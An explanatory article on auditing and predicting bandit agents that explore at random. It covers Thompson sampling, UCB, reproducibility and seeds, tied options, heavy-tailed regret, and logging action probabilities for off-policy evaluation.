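# Auditing and predicting agents that randomize their behaviour in order to explore

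## How and why an agent explores at random

Some learning systems are designed to choose partly at random. A news site has to show both headlines for a story to learn which one readers prefer, and a health app has to send some afternoon reminders and hold back others to learn whether they get people walking. Researchers call this exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it, at some risk to the immediate reward. When the exploration is random, two users in identical circumstances may get different treatment even though the system is working as designed. This makes it harder to predict the system's behaviour, explain a bad outcome or vouch for the system in advance, and how much harder depends on where the randomness enters.

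### The bandit problem

The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an agent has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and collects a reward, which the environment draws from that arm's distribution. The agent does not know these distributions. It sees the reward of the arm it picked and learns nothing about the others, so it has to explore. A reader's click on headline A, for example, doesn't show whether she would have clicked on headline B.

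In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees some information about the case before it chooses. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) describe one they ran in a clinical trial in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*. HeartSteps, a phone app that promotes physical activity, decides five times a day whether to send its user a suggestion, and the context includes the user's activity and the suggestions already sent. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a context into a probability for each action. The action probability, or propensity, is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent chose.

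The agent repeatedly observes a context, takes an action, receives a reward and updates what it has learned. Ghosh and colleagues separate the part of the software that makes decisions from the part that performs the updates. Updates may run continuously, at fixed intervals or when an event triggers them. Between updates, the agent may therefore make decisions for many people based on the same learning.

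The usual measure of how well an agent does is regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) that of the arm chosen in round t, then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If readers click on headline A 60% of the time and on B 50% of the time, each showing of B loses a tenth of a click on average, and 200 showings of B add up to a regret of 20 clicks. Slivkins points out that regret is random, because the algorithm's choices depend on the rewards and on any randomness in the algorithm. Theorists therefore mostly prove bounds on average regret, which a single run can still exceed.

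An agent that always chooses the option that looks best so far may never discover a better one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated such a "greedy" agent ten thousand times, over a thousand rounds, on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In some runs it got stuck. If the agent tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises while its estimates for the other two stay at the starting value of 0.5. It keeps picking the worst arm, and because the estimate settles near 0.7, still above 0.5, it never tries the others.

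### Three random rules and a deterministic one

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average so far. Its weakness is that the random picks don't depend on how likely each arm is to be the best. Russo and colleagues imagine an agent that has tried arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400, and arm 3 only five times with 2. Arm 2 has practically no chance of being the best, while arm 3 might be, but epsilon-greedy explores both equally often.

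Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, grades the probabilities by how good each arm looks. The agent takes its estimate m_i for each arm, divides it by a "temperature" τ, exponentiates the result, and picks arm i with probability

p_i = e^(m_i/τ) / [e^(m_1/τ) + … + e^(m_K/τ)].

According to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), Boltzmann exploration is greedy at a temperature of zero, and its choice becomes uniform as the temperature goes to infinity. The method is still widespread. One attraction, according to *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025), is that its probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates, whereas under epsilon-greedy they jump whenever the leading arm changes. But the formula has no term for uncertainty, so an average over two trials counts for as much as an average over two thousand. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*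 (2017) identifies this as the method's crucial shortcoming.

Thompson sampling derives its choice probabilities from the agent's uncertainty. For each arm, the agent keeps a probability distribution over that arm's true success rate. To choose, it draws one rate from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. It then observes the reward and updates that arm's distribution. An arm the agent knows little about has a wide distribution, so it occasionally yields a high draw. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the agent gradually stops experimenting with poor arms, without a set schedule. In the three-arm case above, Russo and colleagues put the choice probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

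The chance that Thompson sampling picks an arm equals the probability, given the agent's current beliefs, that this arm is the best one, so the method is also called probability matching. The same holds with contexts, where *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the policy as the probability that each action is optimal given the context and the history so far. An auditor can therefore treat Thompson sampling as a policy with definite action probabilities, even though the algorithm can act without computing them.

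William R. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments. He wanted to spare "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", as Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) recall in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*. The method then remained little known for most of the century. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, date its revival to a few studies around 2010 that showed it performed strikingly well. Russo and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the companies that have used it.

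An agent can also explore without randomness by following the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It scores each arm by adding a margin to the arm's average reward so far, and the margin shrinks as the agent tries that arm more often. In the version Slivkins calls UCB1, the margin after n trials of an arm is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds. The agent picks the arm with the highest score, which may be one that has given high rewards or one it has hardly tried. Anyone who has the reward record can work out the next choice, but giving up randomness has its own drawbacks.

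In theory, the rules differ widely in how fast regret can grow. Slivkins proves a bound on expected regret for epsilon-greedy that grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds. Qu and colleagues show that for Thompson sampling, the bound on regret averaged over the agent's starting beliefs grows as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. In noisy applications the gap can vanish. *AEL* (2026) describes an AI agent system that uses Thompson sampling to choose among its policies for using memory. Replayed on the same reward data, Thompson sampling earned an average of 0.490, compared with 0.516 for epsilon-greedy, 0.494 for UCB1 and 0.490 for taking the policies in turn. An operator who gives up auditability to use Thompson sampling should check that it improves learning.

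### One success, one failure

For example, an agent choosing which of two headlines, A or B, to show on a site, with no data on either, starts with a uniform belief about each click rate. The beta distribution, Beta(α, β), is a convenient way to represent such beliefs when outcomes are successes or failures. The uniform belief is Beta(1,1). Each success adds one to α, each failure adds one to β, and the mean is α/(α+β).

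The first reader sees A and clicks. The second sees B and does not. The belief about A is now Beta(2,1), with a mean of 2/3, and the belief about B is Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. Thompson sampling will pick B for the next reader if a draw from Beta(1,2) exceeds a draw from Beta(2,1). The density of B's draw at a value b is 2(1−b), and the chance that A's draw falls below b is b². Hence

P(B) = ∫ 2(1−b)·b² db, from 0 to 1, = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6.

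Thompson's 1933 formula, which Sokolova and colleagues reproduce, gives the same answer by counting combinations. With these data, it reduces to 1/6.

Now suppose the site serves ten readers before its next update. The beliefs stay the same, and the software makes a fresh pair of draws for each reader. The chance that all ten see A is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one sees B is about 84%. "A" is therefore a safe guess for any single reader, but "everyone gets A" is a poor guess for the batch. If the software instead drew once and used the result for the whole batch, the chance that anyone saw B would be 1/6, and if one reader saw it, all ten would. The two versions would expose users to B very differently, even though the beliefs and the algorithm's name would be the same.

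The table compares the rules. In the last column, the two means are still 2/3 and 1/3, but they are based on 298 trials of each headline, which gives Beta(200,100) and Beta(100,200).

| Rule | Chance that the next reader sees B, after one trial of each | The same, after 298 trials of each |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax on the belief means, τ = 0.207 | about 1/6 | about 1/6 |
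| Thompson sampling | 1/6 | less than one in a billion |
| UCB1, T = 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Despite the zeros in its results, UCB1 still explores B, but it does so in a predictable block. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds, the margin after one trial is 3.72, so A scores 4.72 and B scores 3.72, and all ten readers in the batch see A. After the update, A has eleven trials and a margin of 1.12. Its score can be at most 2.12, which is below B's 3.72, so the next ten readers all see B, whatever the first ten did.

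### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same site from the same starting point will soon diverge. Qu and colleagues explain that each step of Thompson sampling depends on one sample from the agent's beliefs, which determines the choice, and one from the environment, which determines the reward. Real computers add numerical and system noise.

The agent's own draws are the most tractable of these, because most software uses a pseudorandom generator instead of true randomness. This is a deterministic procedure that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) notes that by default Python uses the Mersenne Twister, the numerical library NumPy uses PCG, and the machine-learning library PyTorch uses Philox on graphics processors (GPUs). A random policy can then be split into a deterministic function and random bits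 from outside. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot control, writes the policy as such a function of the agent's state and the bits, or equivalently as a sampler with a seed.

Whether the agent is predictable therefore depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has the seed and the agent's beliefs, and knows that a reader is seventh in the batch, can compute which headline she will see. For everyone else, the correct probability that she will see B is 1/6.

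An experimenter can't use a seed to fix chance events outside a simulator, such as whether a reader clicks. In a simulator, the experimenter can control the randomness of both the agent and the environment. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a system for training simulated robots in a simulator built to be deterministic. Five training runs with the same agent seed produced learning curves that coincided. Five runs with different agent seeds produced widely spread curves, although the environment's seed, the settings and the hardware were the same throughout.

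Numerical noise arises because computers round each intermediate result of a sum, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, encountered this noise while training an agent to pick Taiwanese shares. They seeded every random source, and two processes with the same seed began from bit-identical networks. Even so, five runs from one seed ended anywhere from 83 percentage points below a passive portfolio to 307 points above it, a range that covers 70% of the spread across a hundred different seeds. They suggest, but did not measure, that a difference in the last bits occasionally changes which shares the agent buys, which alters the data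 for the next update. Fixing the order of the arithmetic makes the runs repeatable but slower.

Some apparent noise has a definite cause that nobody recorded. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six image-generating models a fixed prompt and seed, then compared the image each model made alone with the one it made while processing other prompts in the same batch. For one model, Emu3.5, none of 100 pairs matched exactly. But when they repeated a run with the same batch and set-up, every image was identical bit for bit. On a shared server, the batch depends on who else is sending requests, so other users' requests can change one user's result.

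This matters more in some systems than in others. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists GPU arithmetic and the order in which parallel results arrive among the things a seed does not fix, but reports that differences between seeds were larger than this drift in every comparison inspected. Lin and colleagues found drift nearly as large as the seed effect. The two-headline site does so little arithmetic that rounding could matter only in a near-perfect tie. It is more vulnerable to timing, because if two requests arrive almost together and swap places in the queue, the seventh reader gets the draw that would have gone to the eighth.

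### Five different demands

People who ask for an accountable agent may want different things, and two of the words they use, "reproducibility" and "replicability", have official definitions. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), written at the direction of Congress, defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. In many cases one can expect "near bitwise agreement" when reproducing a result. Replicability is a matter of degree, and a failure to replicate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

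Ghosh and colleagues extend these definitions to learning agents. Their term "deployment reproducibility" means that identical inputs and model states yield identical decisions at runtime, which an auditor can test by replaying logged states. For an agent that explores at random, the logged state has to include either the position of the random generator or the draw itself. Otherwise, even a faithful replay of the seventh reader's case will return A five times out of six.

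Suppose she did see B, and it went badly. *Reproducing the decision* means recomputing it from the records and getting B again. *Replicating the run* means starting over with new readers and new draws and checking whether the result that matters is the same, for example that the site ends up favouring A. The order of the headlines will almost certainly differ, and theorists have a formal notion of replicability that requires more than a similar outcome. *Predicting behaviour* means forecasting it in advance, and without the seed the best available prediction for her was a probability of 1/6.

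*Explaining the incident* takes more than a successful replay. The replay shows that B's draw came out higher than A's, but not why the site gave a one-in-six chance to a headline with no successes, or whether that was acceptable for this reader. The site gave it that chance because one trial of each headline is very little evidence. Whether the chance was acceptable is a question about the design, which can't be answered by examining the seed.

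*Certifying the system* is the most demanding of the five, because a certificate covers decisions that the agent has not yet made, from beliefs that it does not yet hold. B's probability stays at 1/6 only until the next update, after which a certifier's test of the agent at 1/6 is out of date. If the site updates after a single reader, one more success for A or failure for B cuts B's probability to 1/10, and one more failure for A or success for B raises it to 3/10.

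## How much of the behaviour can be predicted

Someone without the random seed can still try to forecast an agent's next action, how often it will choose each option over a whole run, and how much reward it will lose in total. Some of these forecasts are much more accurate than others. An agent's choices may be hard to predict for a single reader but fairly regular over a million readers, and an agent with a small average loss can still occasionally have a disastrous run.

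### The next action

Given the agent's current beliefs, the best forecast of the next action is the set of action probabilities. Most of the theory concerns Gaussian Thompson sampling, in which rewards vary around each option's true mean with normal (bell-shaped) noise of standard deviation s. After n trials of an option, the agent's belief about it is roughly a normal distribution centred on the average reward so far, m, with standard deviation s/√n. With two options, the probability of choosing option 1 is then

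P(1) = Φ( (m_1 − m_2) / (s·√(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. The fraction divides option 1's lead by the agent's uncertainty about that lead. If the two are equal, the agent picks option 1 with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

Forecasting beyond the next update is harder because the probability will change. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2020), in *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling*, show that under the agent's own beliefs, each action probability is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its present value. For example, after one more reader, headline B's probability will change from 1/6 to either 1/10 or 3/10. Under the agent's beliefs, these outcomes have chances of 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected value is still 1/6.

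In the long run, the agent's choice probabilities approach 0 or 1, as long as its regret, averaged over its starting beliefs, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An outsider who sees the choices but not the rewards can then identify the best option by watching which one the agent settles on. Not every agent with low regret settles on one option. Kalkanlı and Özgür describe one that keeps picking a fixed poor action indefinitely, in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is only a thousand times in the first million rounds.

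The theorem does not give the speed of convergence. It holds with probability one over problems drawn from the agent's starting beliefs. If those beliefs are smooth, an exact tie between two options has probability zero, so the theorem leaves open what happens when two options are equally good.

### How often the agent picks a worse option

Suppose an option's mean reward falls short of the best by a gap D. Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, proves that over T rounds, Gaussian Thompson sampling chooses this option about

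N ≈ 2s²·ln(T) / D²

times. More precisely, the ratio of the two sides gets arbitrarily close to 1, with probability approaching 1, as T grows.

For s = 1, D = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, the logarithm is 13.8 and the formula gives about 2,763 choices, less than 0.3% of the run. Each choice adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 276.

The logarithm comes from the waiting times between trials of a worse option. *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2022) uses these waiting times to prove the formula for problems with a single best option. Once the agent knows the best option's mean well, the chance that a worse option with n trials produces the higher draw is roughly e^(−nD²/2s²). Each trial lengthens the expected wait for the next one by the same factor, so n trials take about e^(nD²/2s²) rounds. Setting this equal to T and solving for n gives the formula.

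The formula is asymptotic, and a million rounds is not close to the limit. Han also gives a sharper expression, which replaces 2 ln T with the square of the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 1/T. For a million rounds that value is 4.75, and the predicted count drops to about 2,260. The two expressions agree in the limit, but here the second gives a count 18% lower.

The count also varies widely between runs. Fan and Glynn show that it has an approximately normal distribution with standard deviation (2/D²)·√(2 ln T) when s = 1. In the example this is 1,051, or 38% of the predicted count. As a fraction of the predicted count, the standard deviation is √(2/ln T), which shrinks so slowly that it reaches 10% only when ln T = 200, or after about 10^87 rounds. The count does become predictable as T grows, as Han's theorem states, but in any feasible run a forecast will typically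 miss by tens of per cent.

Most of this spread comes from the rewards. After 2,763 trials, the worse option's average is typically off by 1/√2,763, or 0.019, which is 19% of the gap. Because the count depends on the inverse square of the gap, a 19% error in the gap shifts the count by about 38%. In the limit, the agent's own random draws add nothing to the spread. Fan and Glynn find that UCB, which makes no random draws, has the same average count and spread. Knowing the seed but not the rewards would therefore hardly improve a forecast of this count, and neither would making the agent deterministic.

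In practice, a bigger problem for the forecaster is that nobody knows the gap, D, in advance. If she knows only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the formula gives anything from 691 to 11,052 choices.

### When two options are equally good

The formula gives no answer when D is zero. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated two options with identical success rates, in 20,000 runs of 10,000 choices each. UCB1 split its choices nearly evenly in most runs. Under Thompson sampling, an option's share of the choices ranged from almost none to almost all. Kalvit and Zeevi call this "incomplete learning", because the agent never learns that the options are equal.

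They proved what happens in two extreme cases. If both options always succeed, and the agent has chosen them n_1 and n_2 times, it picks option 1 next with probability

(n_1 + 1) / (n_1 + n_2 + 2).

An early lead therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the same option again. After nine choices of option 1 and none of option 2, the probability of choosing option 1 is 10/11. Option 1's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both options always fail, the numerator is n_2 + 1 instead, so the agent favours the option it has chosen less often and the shares approach one half. For success rates in between, Kalvit and Zeevi had only simulations, in which the shares spread out quickly as the rate rose above zero.

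When an option's share of the choices is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%, one of the two options gets more than 90% of the choices in one run in five. Two identical systems facing identical options would end with shares that differ by about 33 percentage points on average.

Gaussian rewards give similar results. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) reports 10,000 runs of the Gaussian version, each lasting 10,000 rounds. With equal means, each option's share of the choices looked uniformly distributed across runs. When the means differed by 1, the worse option's count clustered around the 18 choices that the formula gives. Han has since shown that, for any number of tied options with Gaussian rewards, their shares converge to a random limit whose distribution depends only on how many options tie. A longer run therefore does not make the split easier to forecast.

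P(1) depends on the lead, m_1 − m_2, divided by the uncertainty. When there is a gap, the lead settles near D while the uncertainty keeps shrinking, so the fraction grows without limit and the errors in the averages stop mattering. Without a gap, the lead consists entirely of error and shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty, so the noise continues to affect which option the agent chooses. Suppose there is no gap, s = 1, and the agent has tried each option 100 times. The averages typically differ by about 0.14, the uncertainty is also 0.14, and a lead of that size gives the leader an 84% chance of being chosen next. After a million trials of each, both numbers are 0.0014 and the chance is still 84%.

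*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) describes a feedback loop. Noise in the options' average rewards influences which option the agent chooses, and those choices determine how much new data each average receives. An option that falls behind through bad luck gets fewer trials, so its average takes longer to recover.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties can also make the shares hard to predict. In a run of a million rounds with s = 1, the count formula fails for any gap below 0.0053, because it gives more than a million choices. Kalvit and Zeevi note that in simulations of other versions of Thompson sampling, the shares stay random for gaps up to the order of 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million rounds. UCB's shares are predictable at every gap. For a gap of 0.005 and a million rounds, the equation Kalvit and Zeevi derive for UCB1 gives the better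 option a share of about 77%.

Regret does not reveal an uneven split between tied options, because it is the same however the choices are divided between them. The split can still matter. Kalvit and Zeevi mention platforms that assign similar tasks to a pool of workers, where fairness requires giving similar workers similar amounts of work. With Thompson sampling, one of two equally good workers could end up with nearly all of the work.

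### Making the shares settle

Statisticians call an algorithm stable if the number of times it chooses each option settles near a fixed, non-random value. Plain Thompson sampling is stable when there is a single best option, but not when several tie for best. Researchers have found two ways to make it stable in that case too.

Halder and colleagues use variance inflation. The agent computes its averages as before, but multiplies the variance of the value it draws for each option by a factor γ greater than 1. This divides the fraction in P(1) by √γ, so a lucky lead has less influence on the next choice. With γ = 13, the lead that previously gave an 84% chance gives 61%. Halder and colleagues prove stability when at most two options tie for best, provided that γ grows faster than ln ln T and more slowly than √(ln T). However, the agent chooses each worse option about γ times as often, and the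 bound on regret rises by up to the same factor.

Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any number of tied options and show that γ can grow arbitrarily slowly. They also analyse a second repair, which leaves the variance unchanged and adds a bonus of √(2β ln T / n) to each draw, where n is the option's number of trials. This is the UCB margin multiplied by √β. Options with fewer trials get a larger bonus, which makes the agent more likely to return to them. β must also grow with T, and both the number of times the agent tries a worse option and the regret bound rise by a factor of β.

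The theorem establishes stability even when γ and β grow arbitrarily slowly, so it gives an operator little help in choosing their values for a run of realistic length. For example, Yan and Zhong mention ln ln ln T as a permissible rate, but for a million rounds that expression equals 0.97, which would make the draws slightly narrower than before. Simulations are a better guide. Yan and Zhong ran 5,000 simulations with six options, three of which were tied for best. With small values of γ and β, the shares remained variable. Setting both to (1 + ln ln T)² worked well, and larger values mostly added regret.

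For a million rounds, this setting is 13.1. The table uses it for the earlier example, where s = 1 and the gap is 0.1, and also shows what each rule does when two options tie. All the figures are rough because they come from the limit formulas.

| Rule | Choices of the worse option | Regret | Shares if two options tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Thompson sampling | 2,763 | 276 | random |
| Variance inflation, γ = 13.1 | about 29,600 | about 2,960 | half each |
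| Added bonus, β = 13.1 | about 36,300 | about 3,630 | half each |
| UCB1 | 2,763 | 276 | half each |

By these formulas, an operator who wants predictable shares and keeps the random draws incurs more than ten times the regret. The actual increase may be smaller, because regret in Yan and Zhong's simulations rose by visibly less than their bounds suggest. UCB1 approaches its even split without this extra regret, though Kalvit and Zeevi show that it does so very slowly.

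Stability also matters for conclusions drawn from trial data. The usual 95% confidence interval for an option's mean extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its observed average. Han shows that under plain Thompson sampling this interval is valid in long runs for worse options and for a single best option, but in his simulations it missed the true mean far too often for options tied for best. Both repairs make the interval valid for every option, and Yan and Zhong add that the usual interval for the difference between two options' means is then also valid.

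Han's own solution corrects the interval and leaves the algorithm unchanged, so regret does not increase. When two options tie, the error in an option's average, measured in standard errors, falls between −2.57 and 1.90 in 95% of long runs. The averages tend to be too low, so a correct interval must extend further above the average than below it. To make this correction, the analyst has to know which options tie for best, but she may be computing the intervals to find that out.

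### Rare runs with very large losses

In the example with a gap of 0.1, a typical run loses about 276, give or take 105. These figures describe runs in which the agent identifies the best option. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies the runs in which the agent fails to identify it.

Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a refined form of UCB, are among the algorithms whose average regret grows at the lowest possible rate. With Gaussian rewards, the probability that such an algorithm's regret exceeds a large value x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. If regret followed a normal distribution even at the extremes, a loss of 10,000 in the example would lie more than 90 standard deviations from the average and would effectively never happen. With a 1/x tail, its probability is very roughly one in 10,000.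 This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the theorem gives the rate at which the probability declines but not the constant factor.

The usual cause is bad luck with the best option early in the run. If its first few rewards are poor, the agent rarely tries it again and is slow to discover the mistake. Fan and Glynn explain why this is much more likely than the opposite error. A number of unlucky rewards proportional to ln T is enough to keep the agent away from the best option for most of a run, and the probability of that many falls only as a power of T. Keeping the agent on a worse option by making it look too good requires a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially. Even in very bad runs, the average rewards for the worse options are close to their true values. An investigator should therefore look for the error in the short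 record of the option the agent abandoned.

Average regret can be low even when a few runs have enormous losses. It grows only as ln T, but the average of squared regret grows roughly as fast as T because those losses dominate it. A hundred trial runs would probably include none of them, so the spread among those runs would understate the risk.

For rewards that are either success or failure, such as clicks, the tail is somewhat lighter. With click rates of 60% and 50%, Fan and Glynn's formula implies that the probability of a loss greater than x falls as x^(−1.32), so a loss ten times as large is about 21 times as rare. They prove that this rate is exact for KL-UCB and that the tail is at least this heavy for Thompson sampling.

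Wrong assumptions about the rewards make the tail heavier. If the true variance of Gaussian rewards is twice what the agent assumes, the probability of a loss greater than x falls only as 1/√x, so a loss ten times as large is only about three times as rare. Average regret then grows at least roughly as √T, instead of as ln T. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, even if the agent assumes the correct variance. For KL-UCB, if the correlation between one reward from an option and the next is 0.5, a loss ten times as large is only about twice as rare.

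More exploration makes very large regrets rarer but raises average regret, and Fan and Glynn work out the trade-off exactly. If a UCB agent explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a regret above x falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b), and average regret rises by a factor of 1 + b. Doubling the exploration in the example would raise the count from 2,763 to 5,526 and the typical regret from 276 to 553, and a loss ten times as large would be about a hundredth as likely. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a tail this light across all problems of the same kind with a smaller increase in average regret.

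Variance inflation has an effect in the same direction, because it makes a Thompson sampling agent assume that rewards are noisier than they are. Fan and Glynn's result on wrongly assumed variances also covers this case, and for a fixed γ and Gaussian rewards it implies a tail that falls as 1/x^γ. An operator who inflates the variance to even out the shares therefore also makes disastrous runs much rarer.

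## Logging the probability of each action

Forecasts for a whole run are rough, but an operator can record how likely each choice was when the agent made it. With these probabilities, an auditor can estimate how another policy would have done with the same users, even if nobody ran it. The probabilities are easy to store but harder to obtain when the agent uses Thompson sampling. Small logging mistakes can make the estimates badly wrong.

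### What goes into the record

Each record holds the context, the action, the reward and the probability of choosing that action. On the two-headline site, the record for the seventh reader would contain what the site knew about her, headline B, no click, and a probability of 1/6. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that relies on such records and has personalised the news stories on the MSN homepage.

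When the Decision Service makes a decision, it records the three fields other than the reward under a key, which it uses to add the reward later. On MSN, the reward was a click, and the service waited ten minutes for it.

Reconstructing the other fields afterwards is risky because the site keeps changing. The reader's browsing history grows, and the agent's next update changes B's probability. An operator can omit the probability and calculate it later, but only if the log preserves the context and the agent's beliefs at the time of the decision.

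### Estimating what another policy would have earned

Suppose an auditor wants to know what click rate the site would have had if everyone had seen B. She can't just average the clicks of the readers who did see B, because the policy may have shown B to some kinds of reader more often than others. Say half the readers use phones and click on B 80% of the time, and half use computers and click on it 20% of the time. If everyone saw B, the click rate would be 50%. But if the policy showed B to half of the phone users and a tenth of the computer users, five out of six readers who saw B would be on phones, and the average click rate among all readers who saw B would be 70%.

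Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for this by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. From N records, the estimated average reward of a policy π is

V(π) = (1/N) · [w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_N·r_N], with w_t = π(a_t|x_t) / p_t.

Here r_t is the reward in record t, p_t is the logged probability, and π(a_t|x_t) is the probability that π would have given the same action in the same context. If π always picks the same action in a given context, π(a_t|x_t) is 1 when that action is the logged one and 0 when it isn't.

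To see why the estimate is unbiased, take one context x and let q(x,a) be the average reward of action a there. The logging policy picks a with probability p(a|x), so the expected contribution of a record is

Σ p(a|x) · [π(a|x)/p(a|x)] · q(x,a) = Σ π(a|x) · q(x,a), summed over the actions a.

The logged probability cancels, leaving the average reward of π. In the phone example, a phone user who saw B gets a weight of 2 and a computer user who saw B gets 10, which brings the estimate back to 50% on average. The cancellation works even if the agent was learning throughout, as long as each logged probability was correct at the time. It fails if the logging policy never takes an action that π would take. For example, when UCB1 shows A to a whole batch, the log has no data on how that batch would have responded to B.

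On the two-headline site, B's probability was 1/6, so each reader who saw B gets a weight of 6, standing in for herself and five readers who saw A. Suppose that in a batch of ten, two readers saw B and both clicked. The estimated click rate for "everyone sees B" is then (6 + 6)/10 = 120%, which is impossible. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many possible logs, but the estimate from any single log can be far off. If B's true click rate is 50%, each weighted reward is 6 with probability 1/12 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 2.75, compared with 0.25 if everyone were shown B. The auditor therefore needs eleven times as many readers to get the same precision as showing B to everyone.

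A model that predicts rewards can remove some of the variance that the weights add. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) defines the "doubly robust" estimator, which starts with a prediction for every record and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. If the model correctly predicts B's 50% click rate, the variance falls from 2.75 to 1.5. If the model wrongly predicts 90%, the correction averages −40 percentage points, so the estimate still averages 50%, provided the logged probabilities are right.

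### Why Thompson sampling makes this hard

Epsilon-greedy and softmax calculate the probability of each action and then draw one. Thompson sampling picks an action without calculating its probability. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) mentions a Netflix team that called this the main downside of Thompson sampling. The team had to evaluate policies with an older method that needs a log of uniformly random choices.

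Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the probability by repeating the draws many times from the same beliefs and counting how often each option wins. With n repetitions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 1/6 and 1,000 repetitions, that is 0.012, so the weight 1/p will typically come out between 5.6 and 6.5. Halving the error takes four times as many repetitions.

Rare actions are a bigger problem. An action with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never winning in 1,000 repetitions, and a logged probability of zero makes the weight infinite. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true probability takes about 100,000 repetitions. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) points out that small probabilities are normal when there are many actions. Simulation noise also biases the weights upward, because underestimating a probability raises the weight by more than overestimating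 it by the same amount lowers it. With 100 repetitions and p = 1/6, the average weight is about 5% too high.

Simulation can still be practical. Saito and colleagues published logs from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site, which include about 24 million recommendations that Thompson sampling made in one week of 2019. They calculated the probabilities by simulation, using the stored parameters of the beta distributions. That version of Thompson sampling ignored differences between users, so one simulation could serve every user until the distributions changed. An agent that uses context may need a new simulation for each decision, which Jeunen considers too much computation for most applications.

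Jeunen works out the probabilities exactly instead. Option 1 wins if its draw is some value r and all the other draws fall below r, so its probability is

P(1) = ∫ f_1(r) · F_2(r) · … · F_K(r) dr,

where f_1 is the density of option 1's draw and F_j(r) is the chance that option j's draw is below r. The earlier calculation of 1/6 was this integral for two headlines. For beta distributions, Jeunen turns the integral into a finite sum, building on formulas that Evan Miller had derived for up to four options. With two options, the probability that i beats j is

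Σ b(α_j + m, β_i + β_j) / [(β_i + m) · b(1 + m, β_i) · b(α_j, β_j)], for m from 0 to α_i − 1,

where b(x, y) = (x−1)!(y−1)!/(x+y−1)!. For headline B the sum has a single term, (1/12)/(2 · 1/2 · 1/2), which equals 1/6.

The sum requires α and β to be whole numbers. They are if the agent starts with a uniform belief and counts successes and failures, but not if it gradually discounts old data. In Jeunen's general formula, the number of terms is the product of the other options' β values. For ten headlines with a β of 100 each, that is 10^18 terms. Evaluating the integral numerically is better in such a case. Menet and colleagues show that for normally distributed beliefs, the amount of computation this takes grows only in proportion to the number of options, and they also offer a faster approximation.

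Jeunen also covers normal distributions, for which a standard function in statistical software gives the probability of each action. His formula assumes that the draws for different options are independent, which is often false when the options share parameters. Suppose an agent is very unsure how much readers click in general, with a standard deviation of 1, but is certain that A beats B by 0.1. Each draw of the shared parameter shifts both scores equally, so the agent always picks A. The formula uses only each option's own mean and variance, so it gives A a probability of 53%. An operator with a shared model has to include the correlations or estimate the probabilities by simulation.

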